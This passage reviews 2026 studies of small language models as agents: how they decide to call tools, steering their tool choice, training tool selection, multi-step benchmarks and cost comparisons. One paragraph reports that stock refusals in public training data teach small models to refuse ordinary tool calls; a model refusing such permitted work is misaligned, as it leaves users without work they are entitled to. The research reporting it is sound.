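An agent's prompt usually contains instructions about the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a template for writing a call. Gong and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured how likely the model was to call a tool. They compared the "discuss" requests with neutral ones that used verbs such as "handle" or "process".

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | "Discuss" request |
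|---|---|---|
| All three | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the template | About 0% | About 0% |
| Without the tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The model stops calling tools when the template is removed, as expected, because the template contains the instruction to use the marker. With the template but no tool descriptions, the model calls a tool almost regardless of the request. Adding the descriptions makes it more selective.

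Gong and colleagues conclude that the prompt creates a tendency to call a tool, and that "discuss" requests suppress this tendency while "write" requests mostly don't affect it. They found some evidence for this using transcoders. In layers 20 to 23, features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on "write" prompts. One of the suppressing features also promotes words such as "none" and "nothing". Ablating the five strongest suppressors raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while ablating random suppressors had almost no effect.

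Suppression is probably only part of the explanation. When the prompt contained a coding task with no verb, the model called the tool 32.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, "write" verbs raised the rate by 68 percentage points and "discuss" verbs lowered it by 32. So whether "write" preserves a tendency to call the tool or creates one depends on which request counts as neutral.

How the model interprets a verb also depends on which tools it has. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the model could only write files, but in 100% when it had a tool for submitting reviews. Adding a tool may therefore change how the model handles requests it used to answer in text.

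### The call decision at different sizes

Gong and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other models, estimating a new vector for each. The table shows how well the vectors worked in the customer service conversations.

| Model | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
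| Qwen-3.5 4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |

These rates show no steady trend with model size. Small differences between them mean little, because the researchers intervened at different depths in different models and did not scale the vectors to a common length. In all seven models, the suppressing side contributed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much as the promoting side. This is decent evidence that models from several developers make the decision in a similar way, at least from 4B parameters upwards.

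A separate experiment extends the range down to 1.7B parameters. The researchers searched each Qwen-3 model for a small core of attention heads and MLP layers that carries the decision, and at every size the core had 18 to 20 components. They then swapped the core's activity between "write" and "discuss" prompts. In the table, 100% means the swap closed the whole gap between the two prompts' scores.

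| Model | Core's "discuss" activity put into "write" prompts | Core's "write" activity put into "discuss" prompts | The same with random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 60% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 41% | 100% | 96% |

The last two columns are weak evidence about the core, because random sets of components did nearly as well. A stricter test in the 8B model is also evidence against a compact circuit. When only selected connections could carry the "write" activity, it took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components to recover 81% of the effect.

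The first column is more informative because it shows that the 1.7B model depends almost completely on its core, while the 14B model can largely make the decision without it. This fits the evidence from Pythia that larger models spread the same job over more components, although 18 to 20 components are also a smaller share of a larger model. Either way, the core matters most in the smallest model tested, so these results don't establish a minimum model size for a decision circuit to exist. They also don't show that the 1.7B model decides well, because the researchers studied prompts on which the models already behaved as intended.

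### Which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the choice between tools. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it and averaged the model's activity at the last prompt token. The result is the tool's vector. To push the model from tool a to tool b, they changed the activity h on a new request as follows:

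h → h + α × (vector of b − vector of a)

The constant α sets the strength of the push and was 0.7 in the main experiment. For example, to make a model respond to a weather question by sending an email, the researchers subtract the weather tool's vector from the email tool's vector, multiply the difference by 0.7, and add the result once, just before the model writes the tool's name.

The 15 tools form 210 ordered pairs. The table shows how often steering in the last layer made the model write the full name of the target tool. Without steering, this happened in at most 3% of pairs.

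| Approximate size | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1B | – | 45% (0.6B) | – |
| 1B–2B | 31% (1B) | 69% (1.7B) | – |
| 4B | 56% | 71% | – |
| 8B | – | 77% | 60% |
| 12B–14B | 73% (12B) | 78% (14B) | – |
| 27B | 78% | – | – |

The eight models from 4B to 27B range from 56% to 78%. The rate rises gradually with size within each family, but it also depends on the family, since Qwen-3 1.7B is easier to steer than Llama-3.1 8B. The exact figures are unstable, as testing a different request for each tool changed the rate by up to 19 percentage points.

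Steerability levels off near 78% because of a limit in the test. Four of the tools have names that begin with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. Steering in the last layer changes only the first token, so it can't turn one of these names into another. At most 165 of the 210 pairs (79%) can therefore be switched, and the three best models switched 161 to 163 of them. Because of this limit, the table can't show whether steerability would keep rising with model size.

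More importantly, the table doesn't measure how well a model chooses tools. Forcing the model to write the first token of the target tool's name worked at least as well as steering in the last layer. The values in the table may rise with model size simply because this kind of steering changes the first token more easily in larger models.

Wu and colleagues found better evidence of an internal choice in the middle layers of Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B. They removed the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names and rescaled the rest. The modified direction still produced at least 92% of the switches in the middle layers, but almost none in the last layer. The direction must therefore influence the choice in some other way before the model selects a name. None of the three models is smaller than 4B, so the experiment doesn't show at what size this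 mechanism appears.

### Reading the choice in advance

Tool vectors can also predict which tool a request needs. Wu and colleagues compared the model's activity on a new request with each tool's vector and picked the tool with the closest match. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls, this method identified the right tool 69% of the time for Qwen-3 4B.

A small text encoder, which turns a request into a list of numbers and never sees the language model's activity, scored 87% on the same examples. On another benchmark, where the tools were similar to each other, the encoder scored 75%, while probes of the three language models' activity scored 43–77%. The encoder identified the tool about as well as the probes did, or better. A probe's high accuracy may therefore show only that the activity reflects the topic of the request, the usual weakness of probes.

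To separate the topic from the choice, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In Gemma-3 4B, the prediction matched the model's answer for the current order 172 times and its answer for the other order 75 times, so it followed the choice to some extent. The counts were 76 to 76 in Qwen-3 4B and 92 to 80 in Llama-3.1 8B, which failed the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

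Tool vectors are less useful for warning developers of wrong calls than the model's output probabilities. Wrong calls were more common when a request lay almost equally close to two tool vectors. On BFCL, this signal ranked a wrong call as riskier than a right one 74–79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But most of that improvement over guessing arose because nearly all the errors were on tool lists for which several tools had example requests. Within those lists, the signal scored only 51–63%. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the full tool names worked better, at 84–89%, and requires access only to the output probabilities.

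### Teaching very small models to call tools

The studies so far used models that could already call tools. Santillana (2026, *VectraYX-Nano*) trained a 42M model from scratch to answer cybersecurity questions in Spanish. The model is meant to look up software vulnerabilities with tools instead of memorising them. Each of the 200 test questions requires one of five tools, and the model scores a point if its first call names the right one, so the score combines the two decisions.

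After fine-tuning on a mixture of conversations, facts and tool calls, the 42M model scored 0% in all 12 training runs. A 260M model trained the same way also scored 0%. Further training on 296 examples, mostly tool calls, made no difference to the 42M model. At the start of a reply, it assigned a 65% probability to the Spanish word "En" and less than 0.1% to the marker that opens a call. By default, it wrote prose, the opposite of what Qwen-3 8B does by default with a full agent prompt.

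Santillana then used 2,801 tool examples. As in the run with 296, the method was LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each size had four seeds:

| Model | Scores of the four seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 42M | 22%, 14%, 12%, 10% | 14.5% |
| 260M | 10%, 60%, 54%, 54% | 44.5% |

The two amounts of tool data are 1 in 211 and 1 in 21 relative to the 62,513 examples in the earlier fine-tuning. Santillana concludes that tool use appears at some density of tool examples between these ratios, and that the earlier zeros were not due to a limit on what a small model can learn.

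The second conclusion is sound, because the same 42M model went from 0% to 14.5% without growing. The claim about density is much weaker. By the paper's own count, about 10% of the original mixture was already tool examples, and the model trained on it still scored 0%. Training on a separate set of 497 examples, 98% of them tool calls, also produced 0%. The ratios compare the amount of data in one stage of training with the amount in an earlier stage, so they don't measure the density of any mixture the model saw. The number of tool examples, their content or how often the model saw each one could explain the change equally well.

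The scores are also weak evidence of whether the 42M model can choose the right tool. A model that called one of the five tools at random on every question would score 20%, and the released version of the 42M model, fine-tuned on a more balanced mixture, averages 23%. That version has learned to make calls, but may not have learned much about which tool to use.

At 260M, three of the four seeds scored far above chance, so size probably helps once the training data are adequate. But the fourth scored no better than the worst 42M run, and a researcher with only that seed would have concluded that the extra parameters were useless. Santillana also fine-tuned larger Qwen-2.5 models on the project's data. The 3B model scored 60% and the 7B model 88%, but both had already been trained on far more text, so their lead over the 260M model is not due to size alone.

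Santillana also claims that too much pretraining destroys a small model's ability to learn tool use. When the 42M model was pretrained on about twice as much text, its score fell to between 0% and 16%, depending on the fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single seed, and most of the runs included less training on tool examples than the released version had. The run that reached 16% had more, and its score matched the lowest among the released version's four seeds. These results are therefore weak evidence that the extra pretraining caused harm.

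### Training small models to select tools

The strongest evidence that training can make up for size comes from Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*. They worked with ToolBench, a benchmark whose test set here has 1,419 tools, too many to describe in one prompt. The model therefore selects tools in three steps:

1. It splits the user's request into smaller tasks.
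2. For each task, a keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools.
3. The model reads their descriptions and picks one.

A request counts as a success only if the final set of tools is exactly right, with none missing and none added.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen-3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B on about 20,000 requests. The models first imitated worked examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a 402B model from Meta that uses 17B parameters for each token. They then practised with reinforcement learning. In the third step, a model earned a reward only for the right tool. In the first step, the reward was

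reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's tasks whose search finds a needed tool that no earlier task has found. Recall is the average score across the needed tools, where a tool ranked first in the search results scores 1, a tool ranked third scores 1/3, and a missing tool scores 0. The model therefore learns to word each task so that the search works well.

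After training, the success rates were 37.6% at 1.7B, 40.3% at 4B and 41.5% at 8B. Maverick reached 30.6% with the best of four ways of prompting it. Training raised the 8B model's success rate by 21 percentage points, from 20.5%, while the trained 8B model scored only about four points higher than the trained 1.7B model. Part of the gain from training may come from reasoning, because the trained models wrote a short explanation before each choice and the untrained ones did not.

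The comparison favours the small models because they were trained on requests from the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested them on other collections of tools, without further training. The table covers the two collections where each request needs several tools: another part of ToolBench, with 11,474 mostly new tools, and TaskBench, which covers different domains.

| Model | Other ToolBench tools, untrained | Other ToolBench tools, trained | TaskBench, untrained | TaskBench, trained |
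|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.9% | 23.7% | 5.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 4.4% | 23.5% | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 11.2% | 25.8% | 55.3% | 72.8% |
| Maverick, best prompt | 20.8% | – | 80.6% | – |

On the new ToolBench tools, the untrained 8B model succeeds about 12 times as often as the 1.7B model, and training almost removes the difference. With a pass mark of 50% on TaskBench, the behavioural threshold for untrained models lies between 4B and 8B. After training, even the smallest model tested, 1.7B, passes, so the threshold falls below that size. TaskBench has only 103 requests, so ten percentage points is about ten requests, but training raises the 1.7B model's score by far more than that.

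Maverick still does better on TaskBench, which suggests that splitting up an unfamiliar kind of request takes knowledge the small models lack. Maverick is also a 2025 model, well behind the best current ones. The result shows that a trained small model can beat a much larger general one at a narrow job, but the small model still selects exactly the right tools in fewer than half of the ToolBench requests.

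### What size, training and prompt format contribute

The way an agent presents its tools can matter as much as the model's size. Without changing the model, Zhou and colleagues measured success rates from 8.6% to 30.6% for Maverick on the main ToolBench test, depending on how they organised the search. The format that suited the trained Qwen-3 models gave Maverick only 10.1%. A fair comparison of two model sizes therefore has to let each model use a format that suits it.

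Tool names also affect how well small models call tools. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2026) describes a method that generates several names for each tool and keeps the one the model seems most familiar with from pretraining. Renaming improved small models' results by up to 17% without any training. According to the paper's 2025 version, the models' most common mistake was to invent a plausible name for a tool that did not exist. The new names reduced these errors by 80% and other errors by about a fifth. Many errors that look like poor tool choice may therefore come from misremembering the tool's name.

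Between 1.7B and 14B, size seems to have little effect on whether a model has a mechanism for deciding to call a tool. The prompt and the fine-tuning data determine whether it calls tools by default, and a model with the wrong default can look incapable when it has only failed to start a call. Size matters more for choosing between tools. Larger models do this much better without additional training, but training on about 20,000 requests removed most of that advantage in Qwen-3. None of these studies supports a fixed minimum size for tool use. A measured threshold applies to one combination of model family, training and prompt, so a developer who changes any of these has to measure it again.

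## How far small models get on agent tasks

An agent rarely finishes a job with one tool call. It has to use the result of one call in the next, change course when a result is unexpected, and respect limits the user set several steps earlier. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured how far models of different sizes get as tasks add these demands. In 16,542 scored runs, they tested 16 open models with 0.27B to 32B parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison.

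### Six kinds of task

The benchmark has 30 tasks, five of each kind. The models use eight simple tools to search, compare and check records in a small simulated database, or to submit a decision.

| Kind of task | Step limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, no tools | 1 | Summarise an incident and cover every required point |
| Single tool call | 2 | Look up the delivery date of an order |
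| Two-tool chain | 4 | Find a customer's record, then use its ID to look up their contract |
| Branching | 6 | Check whether an item is in stock, then order either it or a substitute |
| Synthesis | 8 | Work out a supplier's price from several records that disagree |
| Long planning | 10 | Put together a bundle of purchases that meets several constraints |

The first and last examples are tasks from the benchmark, and the other four are hypothetical but fit the paper's descriptions. A run passes only if the final answer is right, the model made the required calls, and it did nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Each open model attempted every task 25 times, with five wordings of the prompt, so it had 125 runs for each kind of task.

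### The smallest reliable model

Karmakar and Chatterjee count a model as reliable at 80% only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at least 80%. Mistral's Ministral-3 8B passed 84% of its two-tool chains, but its interval runs from 78% to 90%, so it misses the 80% target. The table shows the smallest model that meets each target.

| Kind of task | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
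|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 0.6B | Nemotron-3-Nano 4B | Mistral-Small-3.2 24B |
| Single tool call | Qwen-3 1.7B | Granite-4 3B | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 4B |
| Two-tool chain | Qwen-3.5 2B | Qwen-3.5 2B | None | None |
| Branching, synthesis, long planning | None | None | None | None |

These sizes apply to particular models and are not general minimums. Qwen-3.5 2B met the 70% target on two-tool chains, but ten larger models missed it, including Qwen-3 32B. Training probably matters more than size here. Qwen-3.5 2B passed 80% of its two-tool chains, while Qwen-3 1.7B, which is nearly the same size but a generation older, passed 40%.

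The targets are also less precise than the intervals suggest. There are five tasks of each kind, so each task counts for 20 percentage points. The intervals cover variation across wordings and repeats of the same five tasks, but not the chance that five other tasks would be easier or harder.

A single task lowered GPT-5's score on instruction following to 80%. GPT-5 failed all nine runs of the incident summary and passed every run of the other four tasks. It had paraphrased the incident in technical terms that the keyword checker did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee treat this as a real failure because smaller models passed the same check, but a model could pass it just by copying the original wording. If those nine runs counted as passes, GPT-5's overall score would rise from 59.6% to 63.0%, slightly above the 60.0% of Gemma-4 26B, the best open model.

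### The break between chains and branches

The next table shows success rates for a selection of models.

| Model | Instructions | Single call | Two-tool chain | Branching | Synthesis | Long planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 39% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.5 2B | 44% | 68% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Ministral-3 3B | 72% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano 4B | 92% | 76% | 72% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
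| Ministral-3 8B | 75% | 84% | 84% | 56% | 16% | 16% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 49% | 24% | 28% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | 96% | 93% | 16% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 100% | 96% | 72% | 59% | 32% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 96% | 72% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% |

The kind of task affects the results more than model size does, at least from about 2B parameters upwards. Nemotron 4B, Gemma 26B and Qwen-3 32B all passed 72% of two-tool chains. But all 11 open models that passed more than half of the chains did worse on branching, by 13 to 68 percentage points. GPT-5 also did worse on branching, by 31 points.

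One likely reason is that a request for a chain sets the order of the calls in advance. In a branching task, the model has to read the result of one call before choosing between two options for the next.

However, the harder tasks also take more steps, and one wrong step usually makes the whole run fail, just as one wrong token makes an answer fail under exact match. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a two-step task 81% of the time and a five-step task 59% of the time. AgentFloor changes the kind of task and its length together, so its results can't show how much of the drop comes from branching.

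### What length does on its own

In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of task length. They gave 15 open models, from 0.6B to 27B, a simulated customer account and asked for one change at a time, such as adding an item or refunding an order. Each request needed one tool call. About half of the requests referred back to earlier ones, and the tools replied only "ok", so the model had to keep track of the account itself. They used the point of the first error in each run to estimate a model's chance of getting a single step right.

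The last two columns below are calculated from that estimate, assuming that the chance stays the same at every step.

| Model | Chance that one step is right | Chance that ten steps are right | Longest task with at least an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 91.5% | 41% | 2 steps |
| Ministral-3 3B | 95.1% | 61% | 4 steps |
| Ministral-3 8B | 97.0% | 74% | 7 steps |
| Ministral-3 14B | 97.8% | 80% | 9 steps |
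| Qwen-3.8 27B | 98.8% | 88% | 18 steps |

Size matters on long tasks because a gain of a few percentage points in the success rate per step adds up over many steps. Only six of the 15 models completed any 50-step task, and all six had at least 8B parameters. However, assuming a constant success rate per step is a rough approximation. On an easier task of keeping a running total, some mid-sized models' success rates differed from what this assumption predicts by 30 to 45 percentage points at some task lengths, because their errors came late. Each model also had only 15 runs per task.

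The same decline appears with real tools. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that used 121 services, including databases and financial data. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. The models' average success rate was 39% for tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more.

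The absolute success rates are probably too low. The benchmark replays recorded results to make the test repeatable, so a model that finds a valid route nobody recorded gets an error. For the strongest model the researchers ran themselves, human reviewers would have passed about half of the runs that the automatic scorer failed.

### Larger models that do worse

In AgentFloor's largest reversal, Ministral-3 14B does worse than Ministral-3 8B on every kind of task, and makes a single tool call correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 84% for the smaller model. But Siraj and Barbati found the 14B model slightly more reliable than the 8B one, so its low scores in AgentFloor more likely come from the way the benchmark ran it than from a lack of ability.

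In a similar case, Mistral-Small 24B passed 93% of single calls but only 16% of two-tool chains. AgentFloor counts a tool call only if it is in the format that the model's server recognises, and ignores a correct call written as ordinary text. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that the software preparing the model's prompts handled this format badly. A developer who sees such a drop should read a few transcripts before blaming the model's size.

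Other reversals look more like differences in training. Qwen-3.5 2B outscored Qwen-3 32B on chains, branching and synthesis. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Qwen-3.5 4B solved 27.3% of the tasks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (25.7%) and more than any 7B or 8B model. The 8B models solved between 13% and 22%. The two largest models that the researchers ran themselves, at 31B and 35B, solved 42.5% and 48.5%.

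### Why runs fail and what helps

Models with similar overall scores can fail for different reasons. GPT-5 and Gemma 26B both scored about 60% on AgentFloor, but their runs on long planning ended differently:

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Gemma-4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10% | 0% |
| Stopped early after at least two successful calls | 39% | 23% |
| Planned but made at most one call | 24% | 0% |
| Completed only part of the task | 18% | 0% |
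| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Called a tool that does not exist | 0% | 36% |

Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four changes, none of which helped all the models they tried it on:

- **A reminder to submit.** Ministral 8B failed the purchasing task in all five runs with the ordinary prompt. A sentence telling it that it must call the submission tool raised this to five out of five. The model had been making the right calls and then writing its answer as text. The sentence did nothing for four other models, which failed before they had an answer to submit.
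- **More steps.** Doubling GPT-5's step limit raised its passes on the purchasing task from one in nine to four in nine, but hardly affected the other long tasks.
- **No written reasoning.** On two-tool chains, turning off reasoning raised Qwen-3 32B's success rate by 12 points but lowered the 8B model's by 9 and the 14B model's by 12.
- **Separate phases.** A prompt that told models to plan, then act, then submit made all four models worse, by 5 to 33 points. Ministral 8B, which lost the most, obeyed the instruction not to call tools while planning and then answered in prose without ever starting to act.

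The reminder to submit is the most useful result, although it comes from one task. An 8B model scored 0% even though it could already do nearly all the work. Zero scores on long planning may hide similar problems. The planning tasks need 8 to 12 tool calls, according to the paper, but the limit is ten steps. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs, and the researchers did not test it with a higher limit.

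### Small models released since

AgentFloor, published in May 2026, compares small models with GPT-5, and both are now out of date. GPT-5 was already behind the best models when the benchmark appeared, so its 10% score on long planning doesn't show what the strongest models can do today. Small models have also improved since then.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models and compares them with others of similar size. Three of its benchmarks involve long tasks: SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software; Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which it works on difficult tasks at the command line; and τ³-Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank.

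| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2 3B | 32.2% | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 65.6% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano 4B | 1.8% | 3.7% | – |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 41.2% | 25.8% | 6.8% |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 72.4% | 44.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 30.6% | 27.3% | – |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | – | 79.8% | 48.0% |
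| Granite-4.2 30B | – | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| K2-Horizon 32B | – | 62.6% | 24.1% |

A 3.7B model fixes two thirds of these bugs, which is strong evidence that models of this size can complete long tasks. It might still fail AgentFloor's planning tasks, because a programming agent can run the code to check a fix, while an agent that has to satisfy a list of constraints may have no similar way to check its work.

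Models of about 4B parameters score from 1.8% to 65.6% on SWE-bench, a much wider gap than the one between the 3.7B and 7B K2-Horizon models. Nemotron 4B had the lowest of these scores but the best synthesis score of any open model in AgentFloor, so doing well on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on another.

The K2-Horizon 3.7B, 7B and 32B models had the same pretraining data, which makes them a fairer test of size. On Terminal-Bench, success rises steadily with size, from 39.7% to 62.6%. On τ³-Banking, the 7B model does slightly better than the 32B model, but their later training differed, so size may not be the reason.

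Later training can also remove an ability. Kovalenko (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that widely used public training data contain stock refusals that teach a small model not to call tools. Training on these data cut the model's accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals brought it back to 84.8%.

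### Trying again and recognising success

A small model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) let models attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times. Tmax-9B, a model trained for such work, succeeded in 55.1% of attempts, compared with 72.8% for GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model. But across the 32 attempts, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and GLM-5.2 solved 92.0%, so the gap shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0.

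Extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out a successful one. The researchers gave each model the same 32 attempts per task by Qwen-3.5 9B and asked it to score them. A random choice would have been right 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge 85.0%. Tmax-9B's choice was right 55.4% of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6%. On one task, Qwen-3.5 9B had succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

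The small models were also worse at predicting whether they would succeed. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen-3.5 9B by 38. Giving a small model repeated attempts therefore suits jobs with an outside check, such as a test suite, better than jobs where the model must judge its own work.

### Searching for a tool that might help

The prompts in all these tests make it fairly clear that the tools are useful. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) studied whether models look for a useful tool when they could also try to manage without one. Qwen models had to solve long divisions, either in text or by trying tools from a set of 4 to 20 with meaningless names. Every tool returned "no result", and the researchers then scored each run as if each tool in turn had given the answer. The discovery rate is therefore roughly the share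 of the tools that a model tried.

| Model | Discovery rate, ordinary prompt | Discovery rate, told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 2B | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 5% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 2% | 60% |

With the ordinary prompt, larger Qwen-3.5 models tried fewer tools. This didn't hurt the 27B model, which solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. Tool use dipped at the middle size only when the prompt said that one of the tools could solve the problem. With that prompt, the 2B model searched through the tools because it couldn't do the arithmetic. The 9B model often relied on its own working and called no tools in 80 of 180 runs. The 27B model was the best at arithmetic but still tried 5.6 tools per run on average.

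The dip also appeared in Qwen-2.5, but not clearly in Qwen-3. Avoiding tools is not always sensible. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen-3 32B tried only 6% of the tools and solved none of the problems by hand. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute the dip to overconfidence, but they inferred this from the runs without manipulating the models' confidence. They also turned off the models' separate reasoning mode.

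Their other test was a game in which a model has to open 9 to 11 locked doors within a limited number of actions. It can search for the keys one at a time, or combine the right two parts into a machine that produces any key. They split the success rate into

success rate = C × R × E + G

C is the chance of collecting the right parts, R is the chance of then building the machine, E is the chance of winning once the machine exists, and G is the chance of winning without it. Larger models generally won more often, but some were less likely to build the machine after collecting the parts. Qwen-3.5 27B built it less often than the 4B model, and Claude Opus built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku. In some versions of the game, searching for keys takes fewer actions on average than building the machine, so not building can be the better choice.

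### One agent or several

Developers can also try to make up for a small model's limits by changing the system around it. In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) tested 27 open models, nearly all below 10B, on 50 examples from each of 20 financial datasets. They ran each model in three setups: alone, as a single agent with a calculator and two search tools, and as a team in which a supervisor passed each task to one of three specialists. The same model played every role in the team.

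| | Model alone | One agent with tools | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that returned a valid response | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Quality relative to the model alone | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Average time per example | 12 s | 23 s | 23 s |
| Average tokens per example | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |

Wang and Brorsson conclude that one agent with tools gives the best balance, but the quality score is hard to interpret. It averages the relative improvement over the model alone, so by the paper's formula a score of 4.85 means an improvement of 485%. Either a few tasks where the model alone scored close to zero dominate the average, or 4.85 is already a percentage and the improvement is about 5%.

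Giving a small model tools made a fifth of the runs fail to return a valid response, often because the conversation grew longer than the model could process at once. In the teams, the supervisor often failed to hand over the task. Gemma-3 270M could not run as an agent at all on most tasks.

The best set-up also depended on the task. A single agent with tools did well on answering questions, summarising and judging credit risk. The model alone remained competitive on classifying text and finding names in it, where tools add little. Teams of agents were best at predicting bankruptcies, though often by a small margin.

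Wang and Brorsson also report that models of 8B to 10B parameters were less effective than smaller ones when used alone, and take this as evidence against the idea that bigger is better. But they standardised the scores within each model, so a low score means that the model did worse alone than with tools or in a team, not that an 8B model did worse than a 1B model.

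## Choosing a small model for an agent role

None of the studies so far gives a minimum size for an agent's model. The right choice depends on how often each candidate fails at the particular job, and on whether the savings from a smaller model outweigh the harm from its extra failures.

### The case for small models by default

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Most of an agent's model calls are narrow and repetitive, so the agent uses only a fraction of what a large general model can do. Other software has to read the output, so one reliable format is more useful than a broad range of skills. They estimate that serving a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving a model of 70B to 175B parameters. They would use small models for most calls and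 a large one only for general reasoning or open conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, gives much the same advice.

Belcak and colleagues argue that developers can fine-tune a small model for its one job and let it reason for longer at little cost. This is their reply to the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always be better at any language task. In the tool-selection results, a trained 1.7B model came close to a trained 8B one, which supports their point about fine-tuning.

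Another objection is that a company serving one large model to many customers keeps its machines busy, while a developer running a specialised small model pays for idle hardware and for staff. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is unresolved.

Karmakar and Chatterjee give the costs below for running their whole benchmark. The open models ran on a Mac that costs $0.50 an hour.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per run | Cost per passed task | Time per passed task |
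|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4 3B | 40% | $0.00018 | $0.00046 | 3 s |
| Ministral-3 8B | 55% | $0.00054 | $0.00098 | 7 s |
| Gemma-4 26B | 60% | $0.0013 | $0.0022 | 16 s |
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | 48% | $0.0060 | $0.012 | 90 s |
| GPT-5 | 60% | $0.020 | $0.033 | 41 s |

Gemma 26B passes as many tasks as GPT-5 at a fifteenth of the cost on a Mac, or a third of the cost on a rented cloud GPU. But these figures exclude idle time. When it is included, Gemma costs more per passed task than GPT-5 if the Mac is busy less than about 7% of the time, or the cloud GPU less than about a third of the time.

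Cost per passed task also treats a failure as nothing worse than a wasted run. A better measure is

expected cost per task = cost of the run + chance of failure × cost of a failure

Granite 3B is 71 times cheaper than GPT-5 per passed task, but it fails 20 percentage points more often. GPT-5 is cheaper overall if an unnoticed failure costs more than about 10 cents. Gemma 26B becomes cheaper than Granite when a failure costs just over half a cent. These averages cover very different kinds of task, and both GPT-5 and its price are out of date. Developers should therefore repeat the calculation with their own figures.

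### The case for caution

Failures do the most harm when nobody notices them. When Qwen-3 0.6B overwrote the fact about the car, it used a valid command, so nothing prompted the agent to try again. Large models also fail silently. Mao and colleagues advise testing each operation separately, which can reveal such failures, but only those the developer thought to test for.

Long tasks are the other main reason for caution. Belcak and colleagues respond that agents already break complex problems into simple steps, which small models can handle. But splitting a task creates more steps that can fail. If a step succeeds 90% of the time and a developer splits it in two, each half has to succeed about 95% of the time to keep the same overall success rate. Splitting helps most when ordinary software can check the result of each step, because the agent can then retry before an error affects later steps.

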